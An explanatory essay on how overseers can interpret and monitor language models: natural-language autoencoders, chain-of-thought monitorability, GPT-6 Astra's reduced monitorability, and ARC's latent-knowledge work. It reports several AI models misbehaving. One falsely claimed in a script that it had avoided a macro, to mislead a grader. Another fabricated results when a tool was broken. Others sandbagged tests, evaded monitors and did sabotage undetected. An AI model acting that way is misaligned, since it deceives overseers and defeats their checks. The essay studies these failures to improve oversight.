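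The absence of a flag is much harder to interpret. On the blackmail test, the NLA's descriptions showed less awareness than the model openly expressed. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each response, and the responses were thousands of tokens long. If a model expressed its suspicion in 50 of 5,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 60% of the time. Sampling was only part of the cause, because even the descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how often a model suspects a test.

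### When no independent check exists

Developers can check many of the NLA's suggestions. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers then found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. In another test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate analysis with sparse features supported this.

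Šekrst and Geld argue that such checks are available mainly where they matter least. Auditors want to use NLAs to detect hidden goals and strategic deception, but the only hidden goals they know for certain are those that researchers planted. If a released model had a real hidden goal, auditors would have nothing to compare the description with, so the description would remain a hypothesis.

I see no way to fully confirm a model's goal, but auditors can often confirm what the goal led the model to do. In training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. The NLA described the line as a trick to mislead a grader. Anyone who reads the script can confirm that the model used a macro and made a false statement, which is enough reason to correct it even if its motive stays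 uncertain. The motive matters more for predicting what the model would do in other situations.

Bazzani and Mossing built a test around this kind of behaviour. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a necessary tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up a result without admitting it. Then they checked whether the NLA's descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records". Because the researchers know the result is invented, tests like this could show how often an NLA misses a fabrication. At present, the scores vary too much between training runs to compare NLAs this way.

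Researchers can also get such a rate from planted goals, but it may not apply to goals that arise by accident. Denamganaï cites work by Szablewski and colleagues, who found that the training method strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret a planted behaviour. Cooney and colleagues found that many models trained to lie can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say.

Šekrst and Geld propose three rules for using NLA descriptions in audits. Auditors should test claims about what a state does, or at least a sample of them, by changing the state. They should report these claims separately from the words that identify the state, and mark any untested claim as a hypothesis. They should also publish how often the checkable claims are false, and treat that figure as a minimum error rate for the uncheckable ones. The first two rules would prevent a lot of misreading. The third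 assumes that claims about a model's processing are false at least as often as claims about the text, but we know only that they are harder to verify.

### Telling a claim from its negation

An overseer who asks whether a claim is true must choose between the claim and its negation. Denamganaï points out that NLA training never involves this choice. It rewards a description for helping to rebuild one activation, whether or not the description also fits false accounts of that activation.

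In his October 2026 experiment, the judge preferred an original description to a copy with one changed claim only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These comparisons only approximate a choice between a claim and its negation. The negation of "the user asks about trademarks" is "the user doesn't ask about trademarks", but the altered copy had the user asking about copyright. If the user were asking about patents, both descriptions would be false.

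The 60.2% may reflect some sensitivity to truth. When Denamganaï swapped one word for another mechanically, without deliberately making a claim false, the judge preferred the original 48% to 51% of the time. The reconstructor's output may also contain more information than the judge used. A small classifier trained on this output scored 0.90 at distinguishing original descriptions from ones with cosmetic changes, while the judge's method scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. He hasn't yet tried the classifier on descriptions with false claims.

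An overseer could have checked all the altered claims by reading the conversation. Access to activations should help most with claims that can't be checked against the conversation, such as what the model plans to do next. Existing tools seem weakest on these claims. Denamganaï cites a study of seven kinds of lie by Kretschmar and colleagues, in which every lie detector failed most often on lies that couldn't be identified from the transcript alone.

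To test such claims, researchers need to know what internal state a model is in, and the most direct way to know is to cause that state. Denamganaï suggests steering a model into two different states while keeping the conversation the same. Someone who read only the conversation could only guess which state was which, so any tool that did better than chance would have to be using the activations. Researchers would still need separate evidence that steering had produced the intended states.

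### Explanations that the model writes

Overseers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, as its own explanation of what it is doing, but this explanation can leave things out. Šekrst and Geld describe 2023 experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes. The models often gave the same answer anyway, so in those cases the answer can't have depended on the missing or wrong steps.

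Other researchers put a hint at the answer into the prompt and checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Chen and colleagues did this with newer reasoning models in 2025. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Denamganaï also cites experiments by Li and Siegel, in which models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. A monitor that read the reasoning missed 16% to 36% of the successful attempts.

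Even so, the absence of a suspicious thought is informative in one situation, when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out some of the steps. In July 2025 researchers from several AI companies and institutes, including OpenAI, published a position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well the written reasoning lets a monitor detect misbehaviour. They argued that a transformer can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it writes the next token, so for a hard enough task it has to use the text as working memory. If a harmful plan needed many steps, we would expect to see some of them in the text. As Gizmodo notes, the researchers called this opportunity to monitor models valuable but "fragile".

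OpenAI's latest results suggest that the warning was justified. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model has more control over what it writes there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card's phrase "substantial decrease". *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a system card passage that reports the decline in OpenAI's standard tests as well as when testers push the model to hide something.

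When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on tests and sometimes complete certain sabotage tasks without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding a code in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the position paper's argument, but the number of such tasks will grow if models can compute more between written tokens.

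Lower monitorability also makes a drop in flagged misbehaviour harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose each model misbehaved 100 times, and the monitors caught 80 of Sol's cases and 40 of Astra's. Astra would receive half as many flags even though it behaved no better. Flags based on a model's visible actions would be less affected, and OpenAI's other tests also indicate that Astra respects security limits better than Sol. But overseers can't tell from the number of flags alone how much of the drop comes from better behaviour.

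Training can make the problem worse. If graders that score a model's work can also see its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good to them while its behaviour stays the same. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the reasoning during some of the training of recent models. It concluded that these incidents were not very concerning by themselves, but it expects that enough pressure of this kind would make models harder to monitor. It still aims to keep its graders from scoring the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

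A model's design also affects how much its chain of thought reveals. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers more than once and so can do more computation before writing anything. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until a model's reasoning was completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, urged the company to lead efforts towards an industry-wide standard for monitorability. OpenAI has published many of its monitorability tests so that other developers can report comparable results. Such tests would help overseers judge, for each new model, how much they can infer from a chain of thought with no incriminating content.

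### How much should safety depend on interpretability?

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the goal of interpretability to a brain scan for AI. He hoped that by 2027 developers would be able to examine a model and reliably find most of its problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Such an examination would let overseers check a model's behaviour without trusting what it said. To meet this goal, a description of the network can be incomplete but must rarely miss a serious problem.

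Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued a month later that trying to reverse-engineer models in detail was misguided. They pointed to years of effort with few practical results, and compared AI systems to other complex systems that scientists can't reduce to a few simple mechanisms. They argued that we shouldn't expect to compress terabytes of model into a description short enough for a person to understand. They preferred to start from large-scale patterns in a model's activations and its behaviour. Their point about compression counts strongly against a complete readable description, but much less against a partial one. The auditor that found the planted aim, for example, needed to know about reward-model bias and almost nothing else about the network.

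In May 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI, partly because researchers can't show that they haven't missed something. He doesn't expect tests of behaviour alone to be reliable either. He recommended using interpretability as one of several layers of protection, so that one method might detect what another misses.

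I find Nanda's view the most convincing of the three for current tools, but combining methods helps only if they miss different cases. Three monitors that each miss 20% of cases will together miss only 0.8% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they all miss the same cases. A chain of thought, an NLA and a list of tokens from the J-lens all present a model's state in words, so they could miss the same cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility for hidden triggers, inputs that switch on a behaviour someone has trained into a model. The model might be unable to put its trigger into words, although a method that doesn't rely on words could detect it.

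### Explanations that only a machine checks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has considered whether people need to read the explanations at all. Its work began with a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system might represent the theft internally, but the video would look normal to us.

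We could train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the system's internal state. We would reward the answers that people judge correct. Two very different reporters would do well:

- **The direct translator** finds out what the system represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that.

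The two reporters agree on every example that people can judge correctly. But when the thief uses the picture, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If people label such an example by watching the video, they will label it wrongly and reward the human simulator.

NLAs avoid part of this problem because their reconstruction score doesn't depend on human judgement. But the verbalizer first learns to write from another model's summaries of what a language model would need to detect in a text. If developers later reward accuracy, the judge can reward only what it can verify. Both steps could favour descriptions of what an informed reader would expect to find in the model, which is close to what the human simulator provides.

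ARC later looked for a solution that doesn't require anyone to translate the system's knowledge. We would first find an explanation, possibly far too long to read, of why the system predicts a visible diamond in ordinary cases. When the system made the same prediction in a new case, a program would check whether the same explanation still accounted for it. The prediction depends on the diamond being in the room in ordinary cases, but not when the picture is in front of the camera, so the program would raise an alarm in that case even if nobody could read either explanation.

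These explanations wouldn't have to be strict proofs. The compact proofs described earlier gave poor guarantees because they had to assume the worst case, in which many small errors all add up in the same harmful direction. ARC proposed heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise, and then revise the estimate. In the earlier example of 10,000 errors of +1 or −1, such an argument would predict a total of around 100. The estimate could be badly wrong if the errors were connected in a way no one had noticed.

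ARC's approach would allow explanations too long for people to read, but it is not yet a practical tool for overseeing large language models. It would also have to distinguish a suspicious change in the reasons for a prediction from a harmless one, such as a new camera angle. An alarm would show only that something had changed, and people would still have to find out what.

### Which questions need a complete explanation?

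How much an explanation has to cover depends on the question:

| Question | What the explanation has to cover |
|---|---|
| Has this model ever tried to mislead a grader? | One confirmed case for a "yes"; every case for a "no" |
| Why did this model answer in Russian? | The causes of that answer |
| Does the new model recognise tests more often than the old one? | Enough to compare them, if the tool misses similar shares in both |
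| Does this model have any dangerous aim? | Everything in the model that could amount to such an aim |

The third question is easy to get wrong, because a tool can miss more in a newer model, as Astra's reduced monitorability shows.

Answering "no" to the last question requires a reason to believe that nothing dangerous lies in the parts the explanation omits, but not a description of how the model breaks lines or closes brackets. No current method can provide such a reason for a large language model. Labelling most of a model's features wouldn't be enough, since the aim could depend on the unlabelled ones or on how the labelled ones combine.

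Developers can sometimes avoid the question by limiting what a model can do. Anthropic's 2024 sketches of safety cases define a safety case, following the UK AI Safety Institute, as an argument that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. If a model can only suggest changes to a document, and a person checks each one, the argument can rest mostly on those checks. The developer needs much better evidence about what the same model will do if it can run commands for hours without supervision.

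Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible, and that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Incomplete explanations could help set that limit if developers knew how often such explanations miss dangerous aims. So far, developers can measure this only for aims they planted themselves.
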